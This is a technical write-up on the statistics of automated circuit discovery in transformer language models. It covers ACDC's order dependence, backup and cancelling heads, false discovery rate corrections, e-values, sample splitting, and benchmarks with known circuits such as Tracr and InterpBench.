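Components that the analysis leaves out still write to the residual stream, so they can act as unmeasured common causes of the components it includes, which violates causal sufficiency. FCI, a relative of PC, allows for such causes. But according to *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* (2022), which applies PC to biological neurons, FCI cannot tell direct causes from indirect ones. That is a serious drawback here, because a circuit edge is by definition a direct connection.

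Non-Gaussian activations are a smaller obstacle. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* describes how using rank correlations extends the consistency results to some non-Gaussian data.

### Causal discovery on activations

Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, learns circuits from recorded activations without patching anything. It predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components by linear regression:

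minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

X holds the activations of all components on all prompts, and a nonzero entry in A is a reported edge. The second term penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The model's order of computation determines which entries may be nonzero, so the method does not need to infer the direction of edges. On benchmark models, the method's accuracy is close to that of EAP-IG.

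Yin and colleagues say that the usual causal assumptions hold only approximately. The residual stream undermines causal sufficiency, and the true computation is nonlinear. The regression's error term is the gap between the model's computation and the best linear fit, not random noise. They therefore do not rely on any identifiability theorem and describe the result as a map of the strongest dependencies rather than a complete causal graph.

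They also argue that the penalty makes this map conservative, because it removes weak dependencies whether or not they come from an omitted component. But it would not remove a strong dependency created by an omitted component. One of their circuits for GPT-2 small links a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". They call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. A patching experiment could check whether changing the first feature affects the second.

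Direct uses of PC on circuit components are hard to find. Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, a documentation page for a set of interpretability tests, lists a PC script for attention heads and MLPs as not yet written. The planned example uses 40 prompts and α = 0.01. With the standard test for Gaussian data, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.40 to count as nonzero, or about 0.55 when conditioning on 20 other components.

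Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, ran algorithms of this family on a transformer's internal representations. But their variables were the input tokens, so the resulting graph describes relations between tokens rather than between parts of the model.

### When either of two heads is enough

Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an MLP that computes

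output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where x and y are the outputs of the heads and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is an OR gate: if both heads output 1, or only one does, the result is 1. If both output 0, the result is 0.

On the test prompt, both heads output 1. Patching either one alone to 0 leaves the result at 1, so each has a measured effect of zero. ACDC tests one head first and deletes its edge because the result doesn't change. Testing the other head then drops the result from 1 to 0, so ACDC always keeps the head it tests last. Gradient methods do worse because the output is flat around x + y = 2, which gives both heads a score of zero.

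PC-stable addresses order dependence by postponing the effect of deletions, but doing so here would make the result worse. If ACDC tested both heads against the intact model before deleting either, it would delete both, whatever the order, and the output would fall to 0. ACDC keeps one of them because it updates the graph after each deletion.

Order can also matter in less artificial models. Conmy and colleagues usually test higher-numbered heads first, but in a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, they found that testing lower-numbered heads first was important for better results.

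### When two heads cancel

Suppose a model chooses between two names and favours the right one by a logit difference of 3, so the right name has a probability of 95.3%. One head adds 1 to this difference and another subtracts 1. Patching a head removes its contribution. ACDC uses KL divergence with a threshold of τ = 0.02.

| Order | First test | Second test | Heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful head first | Logit difference rises to 4, divergence rises from 0 to 0.017: delete | Logit difference returns to 3, divergence falls from 0.017 to 0: delete | Neither |
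| Helpful head first | Logit difference falls to 2, divergence rises from 0 to 0.031: keep | Logit difference rises to 4, divergence rises from 0 to 0.017: delete | Helpful head only |

In the first case the circuit reproduces the model's output exactly, so its faithfulness is perfect. Yet it lacks two heads that each shift the answer by a full logit. Deleting the second head seems harmless only because it cancels the effect of deleting the first.

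In the second case, after ACDC has deleted the harmful head, removing the helpful one would lower the divergence from 0.017 to 0, so the helpful head would now fail the test it passed earlier. Because ACDC visits each edge only once, even the edges it keeps may not satisfy its criterion in the final circuit.

The negative heads in the IOI circuit are a real example of harmful components. ACDC never finds them when its metric is the logit difference. Even with KL divergence, Conmy and colleagues recovered them only at very small thresholds. A run at τ = 0.0575 left them out, while the run at τ = 0.00398 included them along with several heads not in the hand-found circuit.

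The example suggests one possible reason. When the model is already confident, removing a harmful head makes it slightly more confident, which changes the probabilities less than removing an equally strong helpful head does. In the table, removing the harmful head raises the divergence by 0.017, and removing the helpful head raises it by 0.031.

### Backup heads

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two concepts of redundancy from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. In overdetermination, several causes are each sufficient for the effect, as in the OR gate. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and a backup would have done so if the first had failed. Mueller argues that both affect any method that intervenes on one component while others remain free to act.

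The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains backups of this kind. Three primary "name mover" heads help write the right name to the output, and eight backup heads can take over from them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the three primary heads, and the logit difference of 2.57 changed by only 0.28. Removing the primary heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

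Gong and colleagues also proved that this can make circuits impossible to identify from single-component tests. They construct a model with a backup component that is completely inactive while the primary heads work, and another component that is irrelevant. The two have the same activation and gradient, and removing either one alone has no effect. Any score based on these quantities must rank them equally, however many prompts it uses.

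To fix this, they remove the primary heads and measure how much the effect of each other head grows. They score the resulting ranking by the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random other head, so chance is 0.5. Their method scores 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking computed on the intact model and 0.581 for EAP-IG. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the result fell to 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads, which requires the researcher to know part of the circuit already.

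Conversely, real backups can look too important. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that the backup name movers had a larger effect than the primary ones when scored alone, 0.74 against 0.14. When they repeated the measurement while holding varying sets of later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups. A ranking of single-component effects can therefore be wrong even when every measurement is accurate.

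### Patching in both directions

Patching usually starts from the clean run and inserts corrupted values, which researchers call noising. In denoising, they start from the corrupted run and restore clean values. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the two directions to sort edges into three types:

- **AND:** The receiving component needs all its inputs. Corrupting one input is enough to disable it, but restoring only one has no effect. Noising finds these edges and denoising misses them.
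- **OR:** One input is enough. Corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one reactivates the component. Denoising finds these edges and noising misses them.
- **ADDER:** Each input contributes separately, so both directions find these edges.

They checked these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. The table gives the component's remaining effect on the output, in KL divergence.

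| Edges left in place | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern fits the definitions closely, and the gates are also consistent with what the heads do. OR gates almost always combine heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates tend to combine heads with different functions.

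The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour therefore needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. This means a search that rewards circuit faithfulness and small size can improve its score by discarding backups. Chen and colleagues instead add the changes from noising and denoising and compare the sum with ACDC's threshold. They tested the resulting circuits by removing them from the model, which should do more damage if fewer backups remain. Removing circuits of 1,000 edges on the IOI task reduced accuracy to 33%, compared with 40% for circuits found by noising alone. The new circuits also varied less between random seeds, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the search order no longer determining which OR edge ACDC keeps.

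The classification compares two separately extracted circuits, and if one is much larger than the other, it mislabels ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that other gates exist. For example, a component might be active when at least two of its three inputs are. Switching one input off when all three are on changes nothing, and neither does switching one on when all three are off, so testing single edges in the intact clean and corrupted runs would miss all three.

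### The bound that ACDC does give

ACDC's threshold does imply a limit on how far the final circuit can drift from the full model. Let D₀ be the divergence before any deletion, which is zero, and let Dᵢ be the divergence after the i-th deletion. ACDC deletes an edge only if the rise is below τ, so after R deletions

D_R = (D₁ − D₀) + (D₂ − D₁) + … + (D_R − D_(R−1)) < Rτ.

With R near 32,000 and τ = 0.01, the bound is about 320. A circuit that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a divergence of at most log(50,257), or about 10.8. The bound is therefore vacuous, since it allows circuits much worse than uniform guessing. To guarantee a divergence below 0.5 after 32,000 deletions, τ would have to be about 0.000016.

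Actual circuits stay far below the limit. Conmy and colleagues report two runs on the Python documentation task, where the graph has 1,377 edges.

| τ | Edges kept | Edges removed | Bound Rτ | Measured divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 258 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1,343 | 128 | 1.2 |

The bound is loose because most deletions raise the divergence by much less than τ, and some lower it. It has little practical use, since ACDC computes the divergence on its own prompts as it runs. The bound also doesn't limit the divergence on new prompts or the number of wrong edges.

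### What a consistency theorem would have to assume

A consistency theorem for circuit search would first need a definition of the right answer. One option is the set of edges whose average effect in the intact model exceeds a stated minimum. For this target a theorem is fairly easy to prove. Suppose that the prompts are independent draws from the stated distribution, that the effect on any one prompt lies in a range of width B, and that no edge's average effect is within γ of the minimum. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, the probability of misclassifying any of p edges is at most

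2p · exp(−2nγ² / B²),

where n is the number of prompts. With the probability difference, patching can change the score by anything from −2 to 2, so B is 4. For 32,491 edges and γ = 0.05, about 45,000 prompts would keep the chance of even one error below 5%. Effects in practice probably vary much less than this range allows, in which case far fewer would do.

This result does not require causal faithfulness. The gap γ plays the same role as the minimum correlation in the theorem for PC. But this result guarantees only the correct set of single-edge effects, which excludes both heads of the OR gate.

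ACDC could also be consistent in a limited sense. As prompts are added, its decisions would approach those it would make with unlimited data, provided that the order of edges is fixed, no rise in divergence equals τ exactly, and extreme divergences on single prompts are rare enough. The two examples show that this limit depends on the order, so ACDC would converge on a circuit that is not the only reasonable one.

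A theorem guaranteeing that a method converges on the circuit would have to assume that there is only one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that existing methods already assume, usually implicitly, that a single mechanism implements each task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that circuits are not unique unless they are required to be minimal, and that finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable. Even with that requirement, a model could have several minimal circuits, as the OR gate does.

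Finally, the theorem would need to assume a limit on how many edges can interact. Testing edges one at a time misses OR gates, and testing them in pairs can miss groups of three. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so even patching every pair would take a lot of compute. PC has a similar problem with the number of conditioning sets, which its consistency theorem limits by assuming that each variable has few neighbours. A circuit theorem could similarly assume that every edge that matters has a visible effect after at most a few others have been patched. Backup heads make this assumption hard to satisfy, since the eight backups in the IOI circuit can all help compensate for the same three heads.

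## Expected false and missing edges when thousands of edges are tested

Even in a model without backups or cancelling effects, testing every edge separately would produce many errors because there are so many edges. Suppose a method tests 32,000 edges, of which 1,041 are real, the number in the hand-found IOI circuit. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real edge and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't real. On average, the method finds 833 of the real edges (80% of 1,041) and misses the other 208. It also reports 1,548 spurious edges (5% of 30,959), which make up about 65% of the reported circuit.

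Li and Wang (2009), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the Association/Causality Structure*, give a similar example for a network of 100 genes with 150 real links. A 5% level and 90% power yield 135 real links and 240 false ones, so 64% of the reported links are false. In general the share is approximately

α / (α + power · r),

where r is the number of real edges divided by the number of absent ones. In the circuit example r is only 0.034, which is why a 5% level does so badly. Lowering α helps, but the α that would give a chosen share depends on r, and nobody knows r before the search.

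These figures are only an illustration, since ACDC's threshold τ is not a significance level. The error rate at a given τ depends on how much an edge's effect varies between prompts. If ACDC tested each edge in the intact model, and the edges had an average effect of zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts, about 2.3% would pass a threshold of τ = 0.01 by chance with 100 prompts. That is roughly 700 of the 30,959 edges. With 400 prompts, only about one would pass.

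Tuning the threshold is not a reliable way out either. Yu, Kaufmann and Lederer (2021), in *False Discovery Rates in Biological Networks*, simulated networks of 400 variables and ran five standard estimators over a fine grid of settings. No setting of any estimator gave both a low FDR and high power. Even if one had, a researcher with real data could not have found it, because computing the FDR requires the true network. (Their own method compares real edges with artificial ones called knockoffs.)

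### Three corrections, worked on ten edges

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests m. The chance of at least one spurious edge is at most the sum of each test's chance of producing one, so testing each edge at α/m keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. This holds regardless of how the tests depend on each other. For 32,000 edges and α = 0.05, an edge needs a p-value below about 0.0000016.

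The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the FDR to a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i·q/m, and reports the edges with the i smallest p-values. Reporting every edge with a p-value below t should produce at most about m·t spurious edges. If i edges are reported, the spurious share is therefore at most about m·t/i, and the procedure picks the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below q.

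The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works the same way but first divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten tests the sum is 2.93. The p-values below are invented, and q is 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
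| 5 | 0.0270 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0290 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.2000 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.4800 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.8100 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Without correction, seven edges have p-values below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg selects six. The fifth edge misses its own cut-off but is included because the sixth passes, and the procedure selects every edge up to the last one that passes. Benjamini–Yekutieli follows the same rule and selects four, since the third edge fails but the fourth passes. Bonferroni, which uses a cut-off of 0.005 for every edge, selects two.

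The extra division makes Benjamini–Yekutieli valid under any dependence between the tests. The proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in a specific sense, and *Robust Reproducible Network Exploration* (Toyoda and Uematsu, 2024) points out that this is hard to check in real networks. Edge tests in a circuit use the same prompts and share components, so they are not independent. With 32,000 tests, the sum that Benjamini–Yekutieli divides by is 10.95, so asking for an FDR of 10% amounts to running Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.9%.

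### How statisticians added FDR control to PC

In the PC algorithm an edge has many p-values, one for each conditioning set, and a single non-significant test deletes it. To apply any of these corrections, one first has to turn those p-values into one. The usual choice is the largest. If the edge is absent, at least one of the tested sets should separate the two variables. The largest p-value is small only if the p-value for that set is small too, so

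P(largest p-value ≤ t) ≤ t.

*Bounding the False Discovery Rate in Local Bayesian Network Learning* (Tsamardinos and Brown, 2008) used this bound to estimate the FDR among the neighbours of a single variable. Li and Wang built it into the search for the whole skeleton. Their version of PC records the largest p-value found so far for each pair of variables. Whenever one of these values rises, the algorithm reruns Benjamini–Hochberg on all of them and deletes the edges that no longer pass. One new test can therefore lead it to delete an edge between two other variables.

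Li and Wang proved that their corrected version of PC has an FDR of at most q in the limit of large samples, if the distribution is causally faithful, the number of variables is fixed and the power of every test approaches 1. They simulated 48 networks of 15 to 30 binary variables, with 50 datasets of 500 samples each. Ordinary PC at a 5% level had an FDR between about 5% and 35%. The corrected version stayed below 5% on all 48 networks, though its power was generally lower. A variant that drops deleted edges from the correction had an FDR closer to 5% and found more real edges, but there is no proof that it controls the FDR.

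Armen and Tsamardinos (2011), in *A Unified Approach to Estimation and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, proved the bound for whole networks assuming the search finds every real edge. This condition on power matters because a search that misses one edge may never test the set that separates some other pair. In the salty-water example, PC never ran the test that separates rainfall from growth. The tests it did run find a real dependence, so the p-value of the spurious edge goes to zero as the sample grows, and no correction for multiple tests can remove the edge.

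Armen and Tsamardinos tested FDR control on six benchmark networks, with 100 samples of 5,000 observations from each. On one network, control held at every level they tested. On two, it failed slightly at target levels below 1%, and on the other three it failed badly. They suggest that the p-values may have been dependent in a way that Benjamini–Hochberg does not allow for, or that the largest p-values may not have been valid bounds.

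Strobl, Spirtes and Visweswaran (2016), in *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate for the PC Algorithm*, extended the approach to arrows with PC-p. An arrow is a compound claim, so PC-p bounds its p-value by combining those of its parts. If several things must all be true, the largest of their p-values is a valid bound. If any one of them would be enough, PC-p adds their p-values, which is a union bound like Bonferroni's. It then applies Benjamini–Yekutieli. In simulations, PC-p estimated and controlled the FDR more accurately than the alternatives. Strictly, its bounds also assume that no test misses a real dependence, although changes to the search make PC-p less sensitive to such misses.

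A method from 2026 removes that assumption. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, stop using PC's shrinking lists of neighbours to choose conditioning sets. They first estimate an undirected graph that joins two variables if they are dependent given all the others. For each pair they test every conditioning set drawn from variables within m steps of either one, and they correct all the tests together with a modified Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. Where the results conflict, the output marks the arrow directions as ambiguous. Their theorem is

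FDR ≤ (Δ + 1) · α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours of any variable and p is the chance that the undirected graph lacks an edge it should have. With Δ = 4, α = 0.02 and p = 0.01, the bound is 11%. The FDR here also counts wrong arrow directions, as long as observational data could have revealed them.

In the salty-water example, irrigation and growth are dependent given the other two variables, so they are neighbours in the undirected graph. With m = 1 and enough data, the method therefore tests whether rainfall and growth are independent given moisture and irrigation, and deletes the spurious edge between them. It still misses the edge from irrigation to growth, which the theorem allows because it covers only false discoveries.

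The guarantee requires a linear Gaussian model and a much weaker form of causal faithfulness than PC needs. In 1,000 random ten-variable models, violations of this condition were rare at m = 2. However, the method may run up to two million tests per pair with m = 1 and 20 neighbours per variable in the undirected graph. In a transformer, nearly every component can feed every later one, so the number of neighbours could be far higher.

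*PAIR-CI* (2026), a paper on independence tests for incomplete data, points out that spurious edges do not vanish as the sample grows if the significance level is fixed. Correction is therefore necessary even with a lot of data.

### A test for one edge

Patching simplifies the problem in one respect. If the target is each edge's average effect in the intact model, the 32,000 hypotheses form a fixed list with one p-value each. The standard corrections then apply directly, but they still require a valid p-value for each edge.

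Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the effects of patching one edge on n independent prompt pairs, with average S̄ and standard deviation s. The simplest null hypothesis, that the true average μ is exactly zero, works poorly because almost every edge in a trained network has some effect. Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.0002 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.005, far too large to detect the effect. With a million, the standard error is 0.00005 and the effect is four standard errors from zero. Given enough prompts, this test would report nearly the whole model as the circuit.

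A more useful null is that the effect is no larger than τ in either direction, |μ| ≤ τ. The test statistic is

z = ( |S̄| − τ ) / ( s / √n ),

and the p-value is 2·(1 − Φ(z)), capped at 1. The formula treats the true effect as exactly τ, because that is the value allowed by the null that most easily produces a large average. Toyoda and Uematsu use the same device in their network tests, where the null is that the probability of a connection never exceeds a threshold. The factor of two covers both helpful and harmful edges.

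Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05 across 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.005. Testing against a null of zero gives z = 4 and p ≈ 0.00006, while testing against the threshold τ = 0.01 gives z = 2 and p ≈ 0.046. There is strong evidence that the edge has an effect, but only weak evidence that the effect exceeds τ.

The new null also lowers the expected number of spurious edges. The figure of 1,548 is based on every edge outside the circuit having a 5% chance of passing. Under the new null, only edges with an effect of exactly τ have that chance. If the 30,959 edges all had an average effect of zero and the same spread as above, about two would pass at the 5% level before any correction. Real models probably have many edges with effects just below τ, so the actual number would be higher.

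This test relies on a normal approximation, which can fail badly. Suppose patching an edge lowers the score by 0.02 on 99% of prompts and raises it by 1 on the other 1%. The average effect is 0.0098, so with τ = 0.01 the edge does not belong in the circuit. But 37% of samples of 100 prompts contain none of the rare cases. In those samples every measured effect is 0.02, so the standard deviation is zero and the edge passes the test at any significance level. The Bonferroni correction makes the approximation riskier because it relies on p-values around one in a million, far out in the tail.

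### How many prompts an edge needs

Stricter cut-offs admit fewer spurious edges but miss more real ones. Suppose all 1,041 real edges have an average effect 0.2 standard deviations above τ, for example an average effect of 0.02 with τ = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With n prompts, the expected value of z is 0.2·√n, which is 2 for 100 prompts. The Bonferroni cut-off is 4.80, so an edge passes only if sampling error raises its z by at least 2.80. This happens about 0.3% of the time, so a search with 100 prompts would find around three of the 1,041 edges.

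For 80% power, the expected z has to be 0.84 above the cut-off:

n = ( (4.80 + 0.84) / 0.2 )² ≈ 800.

The same calculation gives the following results for the other procedures, assuming the worst case, where every edge outside the circuit has an effect of exactly τ.

| Procedure | Power with 100 prompts | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 52% | 200 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR of 10% | 3% | 370 |
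| Benjamini–Yekutieli, FDR of 10% | under 1% | 510 |
| Bonferroni, family-wise error rate of 5% | 0.3% | 800 |

Conmy and colleagues' Greater-Than run used 100 prompts, too few for any of the corrected procedures to find more than a few per cent of edges this weak. An edge whose effect exceeds τ by one standard deviation needs only about 32 prompts under Bonferroni. The required number grows with the inverse square of that excess, so halving the excess quadruples the number of prompts.

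With 800 prompts, patching every edge of GPT-2 small exactly would take about 26 million forward passes if the researcher reuses each prompt's clean and corrupted runs for every edge. EAP and EAP-IG take far less compute. Their per-prompt scores could go into the same formula, but the p-values would then apply to the approximate score rather than the edge's real effect.

### When the tests arrive in sequence

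Benjamini–Hochberg requires all the p-values to determine which edges to keep, but ACDC has to keep or remove each edge before testing the next. Statisticians have developed online procedures for tests that arrive one at a time.

Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed alpha-investing in 2008. The procedure starts with a budget, such as 0.05. Testing a hypothesis at level α reduces the budget by α/(1 − α) if the test finds nothing, and a discovery adds 0.05. A first test at a level of 0.01 leaves a budget of about 0.04 if it finds nothing and 0.10 if it makes a discovery. This keeps E(V)/(E(R) + 1) below 5%, where V is the number of false discoveries and R is the number of all discoveries, which is close to controlling the FDR. Circuits are a hard case because tests of about 97% of the edges would find nothing. If the starting budget is spread evenly over 32,000 tests, each edge is tested at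 a level of 0.0000016 until the first discovery, the same level as under Bonferroni.

Another online rule, LOND, by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, raises the significance level in proportion to the number of discoveries so far. With an FDR of 10% split equally among 32,000 edges, the level starts at 0.000003 and reaches 0.00125 after 400 discoveries. Benjamini–Hochberg would use about the same cut-off for 400 discoveries but apply it to every edge. LOND tests the first edges most strictly, and ACDC starts at the output, so its search would be least sensitive to edges into the last layers.

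Online rules require that the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, given all earlier results, not exceed the stated level. ACDC breaks this condition because it tests every edge on the same prompts. The working subgraph in which it tests each edge results from thousands of earlier decisions, which favoured deletions that happened to look harmless on those prompts. The prompts are therefore no longer a fresh sample for testing the next edge, and the ordinary p-value does not apply.

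Drawing new prompts for every edge would make the p-values valid, but at 100 prompts per edge it would take 3.2 million prompts. It would also take about four forward passes per prompt instead of one, because each new prompt needs its own runs of the full model, the corrupted input and the current subgraph.

Even with valid p-values, an edge that passes its test may no longer meet the criterion after later deletions, as the example of two cancelling heads showed. An online FDR guarantee covers each edge in the subgraph where ACDC tested it, and those subgraphs differ from the final circuit.

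### Evidence that can accumulate: e-values

An e-value E is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payoff from a $1 bet against the null, so a large value is evidence against the null. The reciprocal 1/E is a valid p-value because, under the null, the probability that E reaches 20, for example, is at most 1/20.

Toyoda and Uematsu build e-values for connections in a social network from yes-or-no observations, and their formula carries over to circuits. For each prompt, let X be 1 if patching the edge changes the score by more than τ and 0 otherwise. The null is that this happens on at most a share π of prompts. The e-value is the product over prompts of

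1 + λ · (X − π),

where λ sets the size of the bet. With π = 0.5 and λ = 1, each prompt on which the edge matters multiplies E by 1.5, and each other prompt halves it. An edge that matters on 70 of 100 prompts ends with E at about 2,000. This defines the circuit by how often an edge matters rather than by its average effect, so it also finds edges that raise the score on some prompts and lower it on others.

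The e-BH procedure reports the k edges with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(k·q). It controls the FDR under any dependence and does not need the Benjamini–Yekutieli factor of 10.95. For 32,000 edges and q = 0.1, e-BH reports an edge with E = 2,000 if the list has at least about 160 edges. The ordinary binomial test gives the same edge a p-value of 0.00004, which Benjamini–Yekutieli would accept on a list of about 140. In this example, using e-values therefore loses slightly more power than removing the factor gains.

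In practice, e-values let researchers check results as they come in. Adding prompts until a result becomes significant inflates the error rate with ordinary p-values, but not with e-values, provided that each bet depends only on earlier prompts. If an edge matters on every prompt, its e-value passes 320,000 after 32 prompts, which is enough for the edge to be reported even if no others are. The remaining compute can then go to less clear edges.

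E-values can also test the average effect without a normal approximation. For a helpful edge, each factor becomes 1 + λ·(S − τ). With the probability difference as the metric, a single effect can be as low as −2, so λ must stay below about 0.5 to keep the factor from becoming negative. In the example with rare large effects, 100 prompts with an effect of 0.02 each would bring E to only 1.6, too low to report the edge. The limit on λ also means that the method needs many prompts to detect real edges with small effects.

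E-values can be used when tests are dependent, provided the hypotheses were fixed in advance. ACDC uses the same prompts to choose its hypotheses and to test them, so e-values are not guaranteed to be valid inside its loop.

### What sample splitting repairs

A remedy that takes less computation is to run the search on one half of the prompts and test the resulting circuit on the other. The hypotheses are fixed before testing begins. For each edge in the circuit, the null hypothesis is that removing it raises the divergence by no more than τ. The held-out prompts played no part in choosing the edges, so ordinary p-values are valid, subject to the same concern about the normal approximation. Because the tests remove edges from the final circuit, they can also detect edges that later deletions made unnecessary, such as the helpful head in the cancellation example.

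Splitting also reduces the number of tests. ACDC's Greater-Than circuit has 68 edges, so Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.0007, instead of 0.0000016 when all 32,000 edges are tested. An edge that exceeds τ by 0.2 standard deviations would need about 450 held-out prompts for 80% power, compared with 800 when all edges are tested.

Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, use a related technique called cross-fitting to test for connections between neurons in a worm. Cross-fitting fits a model on one part of the data, tests on another and then swaps the parts, so that each is used for both fitting and testing. Swapping is more awkward with ACDC because it may find a different circuit in each half of the data, and the tests then refer to two different subgraphs.

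Splitting the prompts cannot recover missing edges. If the search on the first half deletes a real edge, the tests on the second half don't include it, and searching with fewer prompts makes such deletions more likely. A researcher could also test the deleted edges by adding each one back to the circuit, but that brings the number of tests back to about 32,000.

The two halves also have to be independent. Greater-Than prompts all follow one sentence pattern and differ only in the noun and the years. A random split puts nearly identical prompts in both halves, so the test shows only that an edge matters for prompts of that kind. Holding out whole sentence patterns would be a stricter check.

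Splitting the prompts doesn't help with redundancy either. If either of two heads is enough and the search happened to keep the first one's edge, removing that edge from the circuit badly degrades performance on the held-out prompts too. The test therefore confirms the edge with a tiny p-value, but it would have confirmed the other head's edge just as strongly if ACDC had tested them in the opposite order.

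## Experiments on models whose circuit is known

Statistical theory predicts how many errors a circuit search will make under stated assumptions, but counting the errors it actually makes requires a model whose circuit is known.

### Hand-found circuits as an answer key

Early evaluations graded automated methods against circuits that researchers had found by hand, which can themselves contain errors. For example, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak attributed a small model's ability to complete Python documentation to eight attention heads. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the same task, its circuit differed from the hand-found one by four heads. ACDC included one extra head, which Heimersheim and Janiak later added to their own circuit because it improved performance. It left out three of their heads, but two of those were irrelevant on these prompts. Only the third, which plays a supporting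 role, was a real omission, so grading against the hand-found circuit would give ACDC four errors instead of one.

The hand-found IOI circuit does not fully account for the model's behaviour either, since on its own it reaches a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Current methods agree with it only partly. In a test using the *CircuitKIT* software library (2026), EAP found 60% of the heads on the hand-found list, with a Jaccard index of 0.43. These figures imply that about 40% of the heads EAP selected are not on the list, yet EAP's circuit got a perfect score on the library's patching test. EAP may have selected the extra heads wrongly, or the list may be incomplete.

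### Compiled and planted circuits

One way to know a model's circuit is to build the model from a program. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP's operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can compute. Tracr sets the weights without training, so the circuit follows from the program. For example, one program computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x", so the input a, x, b, x gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. In the compiled model, an MLP marks each "x" and a head in the next layer averages the marks. This circuit has 10 edges, and the circuit for another program, which reverses a list, has 15.

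Compiled models look little like trained ones. As Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out, most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of their activations for the task. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers to contain a chosen circuit. Their method compares the network with the program while changing both in the same way:

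1. Pick two inputs and one variable in the program. Run the program on the first input, but give the variable the value it has on the second.
2. Make the same swap in the network, in the component assigned to that variable. Penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.
3. Swap a component that has no role in the circuit. Penalise the network if its output changes at all.

Components outside the circuit still affected the output when training omitted the third step. Training that included this step continued until the network passed both kinds of test on every validation example. The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 models, of which 85 implement RASP programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit.

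Whether even these circuits are correct depends on the patching method. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of values from another input, components outside the circuit also affected the output. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but note that researchers widely consider patching with zeros unreliable.

### ACDC's results in 2023

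Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as the problem of classifying each edge as inside or outside the known circuit. They ran ACDC at many thresholds and plotted a ROC curve, which shows the share of the circuit's edges it kept against the share of other edges it kept. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 for random guessing.

| Task | Origin of the circuit | Area, patching with corrupted values | Area, patching with zeros |
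|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | Found by hand | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Greater-Than | Found by hand | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| IOI | Found by hand | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Fraction of "x" | Compiled with Tracr | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| List reversal | Compiled with Tracr | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With corrupted values, ACDC did poorly on both tasks where the circuit was certain. With zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero, but did worse on the three language tasks.

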